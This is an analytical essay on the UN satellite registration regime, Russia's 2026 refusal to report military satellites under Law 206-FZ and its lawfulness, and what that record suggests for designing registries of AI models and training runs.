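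Russia later became more open about who its satellites were for. Its report for February 2025, which the United Nations published that July, gives the function of three new satellites, Cosmos-2581 to Cosmos-2583, as "Assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence of the Russian Federation", but does not specify the assignments. In the next row of the table, Russia describes the cargo ship Progress MS-30 as delivering fuel, water, oxygen, air, food and other supplies to the International Space Station.

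The United States registers its satellites under a few standard categories. It puts reconnaissance satellites in the same category as Starlink, one that mentions weather and communications. China has said its Yaogan satellites are for land surveys, crop estimates and disaster relief, though outside analysts believe many of them are military. They may well do some of that civilian work, but it is unlikely to be the main reason China built them.

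France was more specific when it registered Elisa, a group of four small satellites launched in December 2011 to detect and locate radars from orbit. It described them as electronic intelligence satellites. This did the programme no obvious harm, although Elisa was a demonstration project, so France probably had less to hide than a government registering its best spy satellite.

The vaguer descriptions probably did not break the treaty. Article IV requires only a "general function", and under the law of treaties, the way parties consistently apply a provision helps to settle its meaning. The main military space powers all used stock phrases for decades. A false description is harder to defend, and the Soviet phrase was close to false for a radar satellite. No comparable practice supports leaving military satellites out altogether, which matters for judging Russia's refusal in 2026.

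### Reporting an orbit the satellite soon left

Article IV sets no date for the orbital figures, so a state can also report figures that are correct but almost useless for locating a satellite.

In November 2007 the United States launched USA 197, a satellite that watched for missile launches from geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. The United States registered an orbit that the satellite soon left on its way there, so the entry pointed to the wrong region of space for almost all of the satellite's life.

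The reported orbits of Starlink satellites also go out of date, but mainly because the satellites are still climbing when the United States records their orbits each month. The government knew USA 197's intended orbit before launch. The wording of Article IV probably still allows the entry. The best argument against it is that states must carry out treaties in good faith, and that a reported orbit is meant to help others identify the object. Resolution 62/101, which the General Assembly adopted five weeks after the launch, would close the gap for satellites like USA 197 if governments followed its advice to report geostationary positions.

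### Satellites that governments left out

Outright concealment was rare. The 17 probable cases in the 2018 audit include two Soviet tests in 1966 of a system for attacking targets on Earth with nuclear warheads from orbit. The Soviet Union gave neither test a name, but from 1967 it gave further tests in the programme Cosmos numbers, like any other satellite.

The United States and China are also among the 17, so each of the three largest space powers had hidden something at least once, though none had told the UN that it would do so as a matter of policy.

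Trackers can also mistake a satellite for debris. In May 2014 Russia launched three military communications satellites, and American trackers listed a fourth object from the launch as debris. The object then began to change its orbit, which debris cannot do, and turned out to be a working satellite, Cosmos-2499. Trackers can correct such a mistake once the satellite maneuvers, but one that doesn't may stay listed as debris for years. A prompt and complete entry in the UN register would identify the satellite from the start.

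### Law 206-FZ

The change in Russian practice began on 7 July 2025, when President Putin signed a law that was mostly about private companies. According to the state news agency, the government had initiated the law, which was the first to oblige private operators to give the space agency, Roscosmos, information about their launches (TASS, 2025).

The amending law *О внесении изменений в статью 19 Закона Российской Федерации «О космической деятельности»* (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2025) adds a paragraph to Article 19 of Russia's Law on Space Activities. It requires Russian satellite owners and operators to tell Roscosmos, the authorised space body, about satellites they plan to launch and those already in orbit, including the satellites' capabilities and condition. Roscosmos decides which details they must send and by when. State-owned satellites operated by the Defence Ministry or certain institutions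 under it are exempt.

The exception is narrower than TASS's English report suggests. TASS lists "state-owned companies" among the exempt bodies, but the law refers to budgetary and treasury institutions, which are public bodies, not companies. The law also does not exempt satellites that other security agencies run for themselves.

Law 206-FZ releases the Defence Ministry from reporting to Roscosmos, which registers Russian satellites and prepares the data for the UN, but it does not mention the UN itself. It does not forbid the ministry to provide the five items by another route, such as through the Foreign Ministry, which already sends the letters to the Secretary-General. Nor does it remove military satellites from the national registry. The 1993 law it amends, *О космической деятельности* (On Space Activity), gives both stronger defence and wider international cooperation as its aims.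 Article 17 of that law, which requires Russia's space objects to be registered, remains unchanged.

A separate clause of the new law lets Roscosmos set the procedure for registration and the form of the national registry. So Roscosmos could, in principle, have designed a short form for military satellites limited to the information Article IV requires, which Russia had been giving the UN for decades.

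The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as its Article 3 specifies, though press reports disagree about the date. Lapointe (2026), in *Russia Breaks International Law by Refusing to Disclose Military Satellites*, gives July 2025, which is when Putin signed it. Russia seems to have kept to its old practice until the law took effect. It continued to send reports under Article IV in the second half of 2025, including letters of 1 August, 20 August and 12 November, and the first military satellite known to be missing from its reports was launched in February 2026.

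### Cosmos-2600 and the filing of August 2026

On 5 February 2026 a Soyuz rocket carried nine satellites from the military launch site at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The American catalogue lists them as Cosmos-2600 to Cosmos-2608. A week later Russia launched Elektro-L No. 5, a weather satellite.

Russia's report to the UN for that month lists only the weather satellite, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026). Jonathan McDowell, who worked on the 2018 audit, identified Cosmos-2600 as the first military satellite that Russia left out under the new policy. If Russia has also left out the other eight, this launch accounts for nine deliberate omissions, more than half as many as the audit found for all countries combined from 1957 to 2014.

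Russia announced in a letter dated 28 August 2026 that it would no longer provide information on government spacecraft operated by the Defence Ministry, citing Law 206-FZ. The UN published the letter as document ST/SG/SER.E/1335.

The letter attracted little public attention for three months, until McDowell wrote about it on X, calling it a breach of the Convention and "a change in 60 years of policy". Lapointe dates the post to Monday 30 November, while Lausson (2026), in *Même aux pires heures de la guerre froide, l’URSS était rigoureuse*, says he spotted the change on Tuesday 1 December. The French title, which means "Even in the worst hours of the Cold War, the USSR was rigorous", is fair about how many satellites the Soviet Union reported but greatly overstates how rigorously it described their purposes.

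According to BlackSeaNews' *Россия прекратила информировать ООН о военных спутниках после информации о скором запуске*, McDowell also noticed that the UN's database contains no Russian reports at all from March 2026 onwards. Civilian launches are therefore missing too, including that of the first satellites of Rassvet, a planned Russian rival to Starlink.

This may be a delay rather than a second refusal. In 2025 the UN took between twelve days and about four months to issue Russia's letters as documents, so a report sent before August 2026 would probably have appeared by December, but one sent in the autumn might not have. Russia had also become slower to report. It reported its February 2025 launches on 26 March 2025, less than four weeks after the month ended. If the letter of 28 August 2026 was the one that covered February 2026, Russia took six months to report that month's launches.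 Reports for the spring could still be on their way.

### The nuclear satellite reports

The news came out just after German media reported that NATO intelligence agencies expected Russia to launch a satellite called Sputnik-S with a nuclear weapon aboard, perhaps before the end of the year. Placing such a weapon in orbit would break Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. Several articles connect the two stories, and the BlackSeaNews title describes Russia as ending its disclosures "after" the information about the launch.

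The German reports cannot have prompted the policy. Russia launched Cosmos-2600 more than nine months before they appeared, sent its letter to the UN about three months before them, and passed the law in the summer of 2025. The policy could still be connected to the satellite project, because American intelligence had been warning about the project for several years, and a government preparing such a satellite would have an obvious reason to stop describing its military launches. But nobody has published evidence that the law was meant to conceal it.

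The old practice would have revealed little about a nuclear satellite. Russia could have registered it with the usual phrase about assignments for the Defence Ministry, and the UN had no means of checking.

### Is the refusal lawful?

Russia is a party to the Convention, which the Soviet Union ratified in January 1978. The satellites went into Earth orbit from Russian territory on a Russian military rocket, so Russia is a launching State on any reading of Article I. Nothing suggests that another country took part in the launch and agreed to register them. Russia therefore had to enter them on its national registry under Article II and send the five items to the Secretary-General under Article IV.

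Russia's only reported justification is its own law, which is not a valid defence. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law" to justify failing to perform a treaty. That convention covers only treaties that states concluded after it entered into force for them, and the Registration Convention was concluded earlier. But the rule is also part of customary international law, so it binds Russia either way.

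Article 15 of Russia's constitution also gives treaties priority over statutes where the two conflict. It is unclear whether they conflict here, since the Defence Ministry could obey Law 206-FZ and still help the Foreign Ministry write to the UN.

Article IV requires a state to report the objects "carried on" its registry, so Russia could make the narrower argument that it has nothing to report if the Defence Ministry tells Roscosmos nothing and Roscosmos enters nothing. But Article II requires Russia to enter the satellites in a national registry, so Russia would breach Article II instead. If Russia keeps its military satellites on a secret national list, they are on a registry and Article IV applies to them.

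The phrase "as soon as practicable" cannot justify Russia's announced refusal to report either. It has allowed delays of months and even years, and Russia might have used it as an excuse if it had quietly stopped filing.

The United States has registered spy satellites under a heading about weather and communications and has left out a few secret ones. A more political defence of Russia would be that other countries do not follow the Convention honestly, and that Russia has only been open about what they do in private. This complaint has some force, but not as a legal argument. Even a poor American entry normally acknowledges that the satellite exists and belongs to the United States. A serious breach by one party can sometimes entitle others to suspend a treaty, but they have to notify the other parties and give reasons, and the reported contents of the August letter include no such notice.

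Russia could also plead national security. The Convention has no exception for it, but general international law recognises a plea of necessity when a state has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Russia would struggle to meet that test. It had registered military satellites in peace and war, including during the first years of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and foreign radars can measure the orbits whether or not Russia reports them.

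Russia could have lawfully withdrawn from the Convention under Article XI by writing to the Secretary-General and waiting a year, but there are no reports that it has done so. If it had given notice with the August letter, the withdrawal would have taken effect in August 2027, and Russia would still have had to report everything it launched before then. After withdrawing, it would still have had the weaker duty to share information under the Outer Space Treaty.

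Russia has so far refused only part of the Convention, which may suit it better than formally withdrawing. It can keep registering its civilian satellites, and it avoids the attention that a withdrawal would bring. In *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (Gohd, 2026), McDowell called the letter "a very clear statement that they don't want to play anymore". According to BlackSeaNews, he also pointed out that Russia has not admitted to breaking any obligation.

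### Reactions so far

Press coverage up to 5 December 2026 mentions no protest by another government and no public statement from UNOOSA. Most of the criticism in it comes from McDowell and the journalists themselves. Governments may have complained privately, and the news was only a few days old, although the UN had held the letter since the end of August.

UNOOSA can ask Russia about the missing satellites but cannot compel an answer. Other parties have slightly more options. Under the UN International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, which many courts treat as a guide, a state that has suffered no damage can still demand that another stop breaching a duty owed to a whole group of countries. The duty to keep a public register for everyone's use may well qualify, so a government could protest on this basis without waiting for a collision.

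A state that objected to Russia's refusal would have trouble taking the matter to court, since the Convention has no dispute procedure and Russia does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Russia could also block any formal criticism in COPUOS.

If the other parties do not object for several years, Russia could begin to argue that they accept its reading of the Convention, and other governments that find registration inconvenient could copy it. A short written objection from a few parties would not bring the satellites onto the register, but it would make it harder for Russia to claim acceptance and for other governments to follow its example.

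### What other countries can still find out

Most of what Russia used to report about its military satellites is still available from other sources. The table compares one of Russia's last ordinary entries with what is known about a satellite it launched exactly a year later.

| Article IV item | Cosmos-2581, launched 5 February 2025 | Cosmos-2600, launched 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launching State | Russia's own acknowledgement to the UN | Clear from the launch site and rocket |
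| Designator or registration number | Russian number 3794-2025-001 | International designator 2026-023A, from American trackers |
| Date and place of launch | Reported by Russia | Known from tracking and news reports |
| Orbit | 579 by 593 km, inclination 81.99°, period 96.4 minutes | About 314 by 330 km, inclination 96.63°, period 91.0 minutes, from American tracking |
| General function | "Assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence" | No official description to the UN |

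The American figures are at least as good as Russia's for finding the satellite, because American trackers update their data regularly, while Russia sent the UN one set of figures and did not update it. Lapointe writes that satellite trackers should still be able to follow anything Russia's military puts in orbit.

McDowell also told Space.com that if Russia leaves a satellite out of its reports to the UN, outsiders can conclude that it is military. This inference works only while Russia reports its other satellites promptly. With no Russian reports available from March onwards, an unreported satellite could equally be a spy satellite, a Rassvet satellite or a student cubesat.

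The official name and description are harder to replace. For about three months after the launch, the American catalogue identified only one of the nine satellites by name. It then added the names Cosmos-2601 to Cosmos-2608. The description, "assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence", never distinguished a communications satellite from a weapon, so its loss removes little information. But it did confirm that a satellite was military, which outsiders now have to infer.

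Russia still acknowledges launching these satellites. Militarnyi's *Russia Launched Three Military Satellites Into Space* (2026) describes another classified launch from Plesetsk on 17 April, which the Defence Ministry itself announced. The ministry said that all the satellites had reached their intended orbits and that the Russian Aerospace Forces had taken control of them. Such statements are useful evidence of ownership, but the ministry can choose which launches to announce and need not identify each satellite. Both the ministry and Roscosmos also cut back what they published about launches during 2026.

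The register may also stop showing when military satellites come down. Russia used to report re-entries reliably. It launched nothing in January 2025, but its report to the United Nations for that month still listed three re-entries, including that of Cosmos-1378, a Soviet satellite from 1982. The exception in Law 206-FZ covers satellites already in orbit as well as new ones, so the Defence Ministry need not tell Roscosmos when an old one burns up. Russia must still notify the UN about every satellite it has already registered. Roscosmos could do this from tracking data, but it is unclear whether it will.

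The missing acknowledgement would matter most if a satellite caused damage. When Cosmos 954 fell on Canada, the Soviet Union had already told the UN about its launch. Cosmos-2600 orbits at about 320 kilometres, low enough for the atmosphere to bring it down within months unless it uses its engines to stay up. If pieces of it hit another country, Russia's failure to register it would not reduce Russia's liability, but the victim would have to prove whose satellite it was from tracking data, the debris and any public statements by the Defence Ministry.

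If Russia has also left Cosmos-2600 off its national registry, it has a weaker claim under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty to jurisdiction over the satellite and to the return of any pieces found abroad. To strengthen that claim, Russia would have to show that it had entered the satellite in its national registry, and then explain why it had not told the UN.

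## What the record suggests for registries of AI models and training runs

No international register of AI models or training runs exists. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024 is the only binding treaty on AI, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it creates no duties specific to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Union and China make some developers report to them. The United States had a reporting rule from 2023 until January 2025. Researchers have proposed national registries and drafted treaties under which states would report large training runs to an international body.

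### Laws and proposals since 2023

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that each government keep a confidential list of the most powerful models. Developers would disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The threshold for registration would start slightly above GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. Nobody could lawfully deploy an unregistered model or buy services based on one, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Hadfield adds in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that a government could stop a dangerous model quickly by suspending its registration.

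*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register a model before public deployment, check the entry twice a year, and pay a percentage of their annual turnover if they fail to comply. Developers would have to describe their safety tests, but the model would not have to pass any.

The United States came closest to a register of training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report any model they had trained, were training or planned to train with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps). When McKernon and colleagues published their proposal in September 2024, no existing model had passed that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

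Nothing equivalent has replaced it. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, but they can decline. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a Senate bill, S.5061, that would create a public registry of frontier models and require developers to register before selling them. In July the firm thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that a House bill from the same month, the FRONTIER Act, would bring back the 10²⁶ threshold for transparency and incident reports. Some states already require developers to publish reports on new frontier models, but this does not put the models on a central list.

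The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the test, or after it "becomes known" that it will. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself. It must also publish a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets.

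China announced its algorithm registry in 2021. Developers of algorithms that generate content or could sway public opinion had to file basic data within ten days of publication, according to a 2024 description by McKernon and colleagues.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI much more intelligent than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require states to report every training run above 10²² operations before it begins and to ban runs above 10²⁴. Runs between the two limits would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. States would also have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. MIRI's *Summary* (2026)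 keeps the same limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty, under which AI safety institutes would audit developers above a threshold and could pause their work.

No published AI proposal seems to take the UN register as its model. Hadfield compares her registry with those for cars, companies and securities, and Scher and colleagues cite arms control treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the nuclear and civil aviation agencies among the usual models. According to Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty*, Verity Harding, a DeepMind researcher, recommended the treaty for its short, firm list of principles, not for registration. The comparison below is therefore based on the texts of the treaties, laws and proposals, and their drafters have not endorsed it.

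### What triggers an entry, and when

| | UN register | EU AI Act | MIRI draft treaty | National registry (McKernon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Launch into orbit or beyond | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Training run above 10²² operations | Deployment of a model above the threshold |
| Who reports | One launching State | The developer | The state with jurisdiction | The developer |
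| Deadline | "As soon as practicable" after launch | Two weeks | Before the run starts | Before deployment |
| Later changes | Mostly optional | No fixed schedule in Article 52 | Changes during a run when made; chip register every 90 days | Check twice a year |
| Who can read it | Everyone | Everyone, for the list of models | The treaty's technical body, the United States and China | The government |

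Launches are easy to write rules for because each has a date and the satellite either reaches orbit or does not. Training has no such natural boundary, so each rule sets a threshold in computing operations, and the thresholds in use differ by a factor of 10,000. Better algorithms also let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a threshold that covers only the most powerful models one year may miss dangerous ones later.

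Developers and regulators must also agree on which computation to count. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and later adds another 4 × 10²⁴. The model passes a threshold of 10²⁵ only if the rule adds the two together, as the EU's does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes a disagreement over whether to include computation used to improve or run a finished model. This could matter a good deal, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that much of the danger will come from those later stages.

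McKernon and colleagues avoid part of this problem by making deployment the trigger for registration. But a developer could then train a powerful model, use it only internally and never register it. Hadfield treats internal use as an open question. The gap is serious if the aim is to know what the leading companies can do, because they can use a model for their own research long before they sell it.

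Reporting in advance is easier for AI than for satellites. Nobody can confirm a satellite's orbit until after launch, but a developer has to book chips for a training run and so knows roughly how large it will be. The model's capabilities become clear only after training. A sensible registry would therefore take a short entry before the run and a fuller one afterwards. One government told UNOOSA that it does much the same when it licenses satellites.

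The EU's two-week deadline already improves on the Convention's "as soon as practicable", because it makes clear when a developer is late.

### One model in three countries

Suppose a company in state A trains a model with 5 × 10²³ operations in a rented data centre in state B. It then sells a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a firm in state C. The firm trains the model further and sells services based on it.

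The launching-State rule could carry over almost word for word. A "training State" would be one that trains a model, procures its training, or whose territory or facility is used. If a company's actions count as its state's, a model that a company from one state trains in another would have two training States, and they would have to choose which of them registers it.

| Duty | Under the launching-State rule | What remains unclear |
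|---|---|---|
| Report the training run | A or B, by agreement | Which one, if they never discuss it |
| Report the sale | Nobody has to | Whether the entry also covers the copy in C |
| Report further training | No rule | Whether C becomes the training State of a new model |
| Supervise the firm in C | C, if AI had a rule like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty | How C learns that the firm has the weights |
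| Pay for harm | A and B, permanently, if AI had a liability treaty like the one for space | Why B should pay for a use it never knew about |
| Report the end of the model's use | The state that registered it | How anyone could confirm that no copy remains |

A state that hosts a data centre is in a weaker position to register a training run than a state with a launch site is to register a satellite. A launch company knows that it is carrying a satellite, but a cloud company may rent out chips without knowing what its customer runs on them. The developer knows the size of the run, the data and the purpose, so its home state is the better default for registration. The host state, however, can send inspectors to count the chips. The best arrangement may be for the developer's home state to register the model and the host state to register the data centre, so that someone could compare the two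 lists and notice heavy use of chips with no matching run.

A funder in a fourth country would again raise the argument over what "procures" means. An investor with a few shares has hardly procured the training, but a bank that orders a model for its own use probably has. In cases between these, the answer could depend on the contract's wording, as it did when the Netherlands denied having procured the launches of NSS-6 and NSS-7.

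The MIRI draft requires each party to report runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so A and B could both have to report the same run, A because of the company's nationality and B because the data centre is there. Two entries would cause confusion on the UN register, where registration carries jurisdiction over the satellite. They would do little harm in an AI registry, because weights are always on a computer in some country, whose government can apply its own law there. An AI registry therefore does not need the rule that each object has a single State of registry, which causes much of the trouble over satellites.

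C's position is harder because, if it is not a training State, it can never register the model, just as a buyer's state cannot register a satellite sold in orbit. A's company also keeps its own copy after the sale, so one entry would cover two models in two countries, and they would become less alike as each company continued training its own.

The draft by Scher and colleagues regulates further training according to how much computation it uses. If C's firm used 5 × 10²¹ operations, C would have nothing to report. At 5 × 10²², it would have to report the run in advance and get approval, and at 2 × 10²³ the run would be illegal. These thresholds are clearer than anything in space law. But Articles IV and V require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips and no notice for transferring weights, which a company can copy in hours. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop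 people from using weights once a developer has published them.

Rules based on the market handle the sale better. Under Hadfield's scheme, C's firm would have to check that the model was on C's registry before using it, wherever its developer had trained it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act likewise covers developers based outside the EU if they place models on the EU market. Masson-Zwaan and colleagues have recommended a similar condition for satellite operators. But a model that nobody offers for sale in a country with such a rule may never appear on any registry.

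Copying the space rules on liability would be a mistake. If B stayed liable for every later use of a model because it hosted the data centre, it would have a strong reason to deny being a training State. Fear of liability already makes some governments reluctant to register satellites.

### How many entries, and whose secrets?

According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, far fewer than the number of space objects states now register in a year. A small office could therefore run a register with a high compute threshold, at least at first.

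The MIRI draft's lower limit of 10²² operations would cover far more. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform that many in about a week at full speed, so universities and small companies could reach the limit. Each report would also include all the training code and data, whereas the Convention requires five short items, and UNOOSA has struggled to publish even spreadsheets of satellites promptly. McKernon and colleagues propose reducing the work by grouping related models into families and having developers keep full details only for the most capable ones.

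Military work is another difficulty. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. S.5061 would apply when a company brings a model into commerce, so it would probably not cover a model that an agency built for itself. The MIRI draft does cover governments' own training runs. It allows exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology, but mentions none for armed forces.

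Governments could accept the Convention's lack of a military exception partly because they could describe a spy satellite with a vague phrase. Under the MIRI draft, a defence ministry would have to show foreign inspectors its code and data. An earlier version of the text, *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, would have kept information about declared runs from other parties unless the runs broke the treaty. The 2025 version lets the technical body share that information with the United States and China. That makes checking easier, but gives every other government more reason to worry about its secrets.

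If states could easily leave an AI treaty, they might be less tempted to violate it quietly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builder has taken to complete a frontier data centre. He argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. Russia's refusal to report military satellites suggests that a right to withdraw does not always prevent violations, because the Registration Convention already allowed withdrawal and Russia seems not to have used it.

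### What outsiders can see

Jakhu and colleagues could list each unregistered payload in their 2018 audit because outsiders can track satellites, but nobody has a similar list of training runs to check a registry against.

Large data centres are visible. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s or their equivalent are hard to hide, because of their size and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find sites down to about 10,000. The time a site needs for a run is

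*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r* × *u*)

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *r* the speed of one chip (989 trillion operations a second for an H100) and *u* the share of that speed the site achieves in practice. If *u* is one half, the times are:

| Size of site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 23 days | 8 months | 6 years |
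| 10,000 H100s | 2 days | 23 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |

A site just small enough to escape detection by foreign intelligence could thus exceed the EU's threshold in less than a month and the MIRI draft's ban threshold in a few days. Newer chips would shorten these times.

Even when outsiders find the building, they cannot see what the chips are doing. The same hardware can train a new model or answer questions for users of an old one. Scher and colleagues therefore propose putting inspectors inside, and estimate that chips able to report their own use securely are two to five years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise says that international proposals in general depend on technology that is not yet good enough for the job.

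A released model leaves a public trace, but outsiders often have to guess how much computation went into it. A model kept inside a company or a ministry may leave no trace at all. Officials would know how many training runs developers had declared but not how many had taken place, so nobody could work out what share of them an AI registry covered.

### Is a weak register worth having?

Hadfield and colleagues argue that even a simple registry would separate developers willing to follow a modest rule from those who evade it and deserve a closer look. The UN register partly supports this argument, since Russia's omission of its military satellites stood out. But people noticed the omission only because they could see the satellites. A registry alone can't distinguish a developer hiding a secret training run from one with nothing to declare.

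The argument is stronger for models on sale, because their existence is public and a regulator, customer or rival can check whether they are on the list. An entry would also name a responsible company before anything went wrong, just as the Soviet entry for Cosmos 954 named a responsible state. Running the registry would give officials practice in judging what developers tell them, which McKernon and colleagues count among its main benefits.

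Outside checking works best if at least part of the registry is open. McDowell could list the satellites missing from the UN register only because anyone may read it, and his list seems to have prompted some governments to register theirs. Hadfield wants disclosures to go only to the government, which protects trade secrets but leaves outsiders unable to spot missing entries. Publishing each model's name, developer and registration date would burden developers very little, and the other details could stay confidential. The EU's list could work this way.

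The case against a register is that it can make governments feel safer than they are. They may assume that the list of declared runs is nearly complete and relax their other monitoring. Few of the gaps in the UN register looked deliberate, but the AI training runs most likely to be missing are those whose owners have the most to hide. Scher and colleagues regard a single secret project to build superintelligence as a potential catastrophe, and anyone who shares that fear would consider even a register that covered 95 per cent of runs a failure.

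Under-reporting has already appeared in a related part of the AI Act, the duty to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. Vague terms similarly let governments leave satellites unregistered.

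An AI treaty also cannot count on embarrassment to keep states honest. Finke assumes that the great powers could not halt one another's AI development, so a violation would mainly hurt the violator's reputation. Russia's letter to the UN seems to have done its reputation little harm so far. Other countries might care far more about a secret training run than about a missing satellite entry, and might react more strongly, but they would have to discover it first.

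The two sides are mostly arguing about different uses of a register. A register with gaps is much better than none for tracing who is responsible for a model on the market, and the EU has shown that it is possible to set a fixed deadline and create a power to list developers that do not come forward. But a register is nearly useless for proving that no state is secretly training a forbidden model, unless it is combined with inspections and chip records that could contradict a false declaration.
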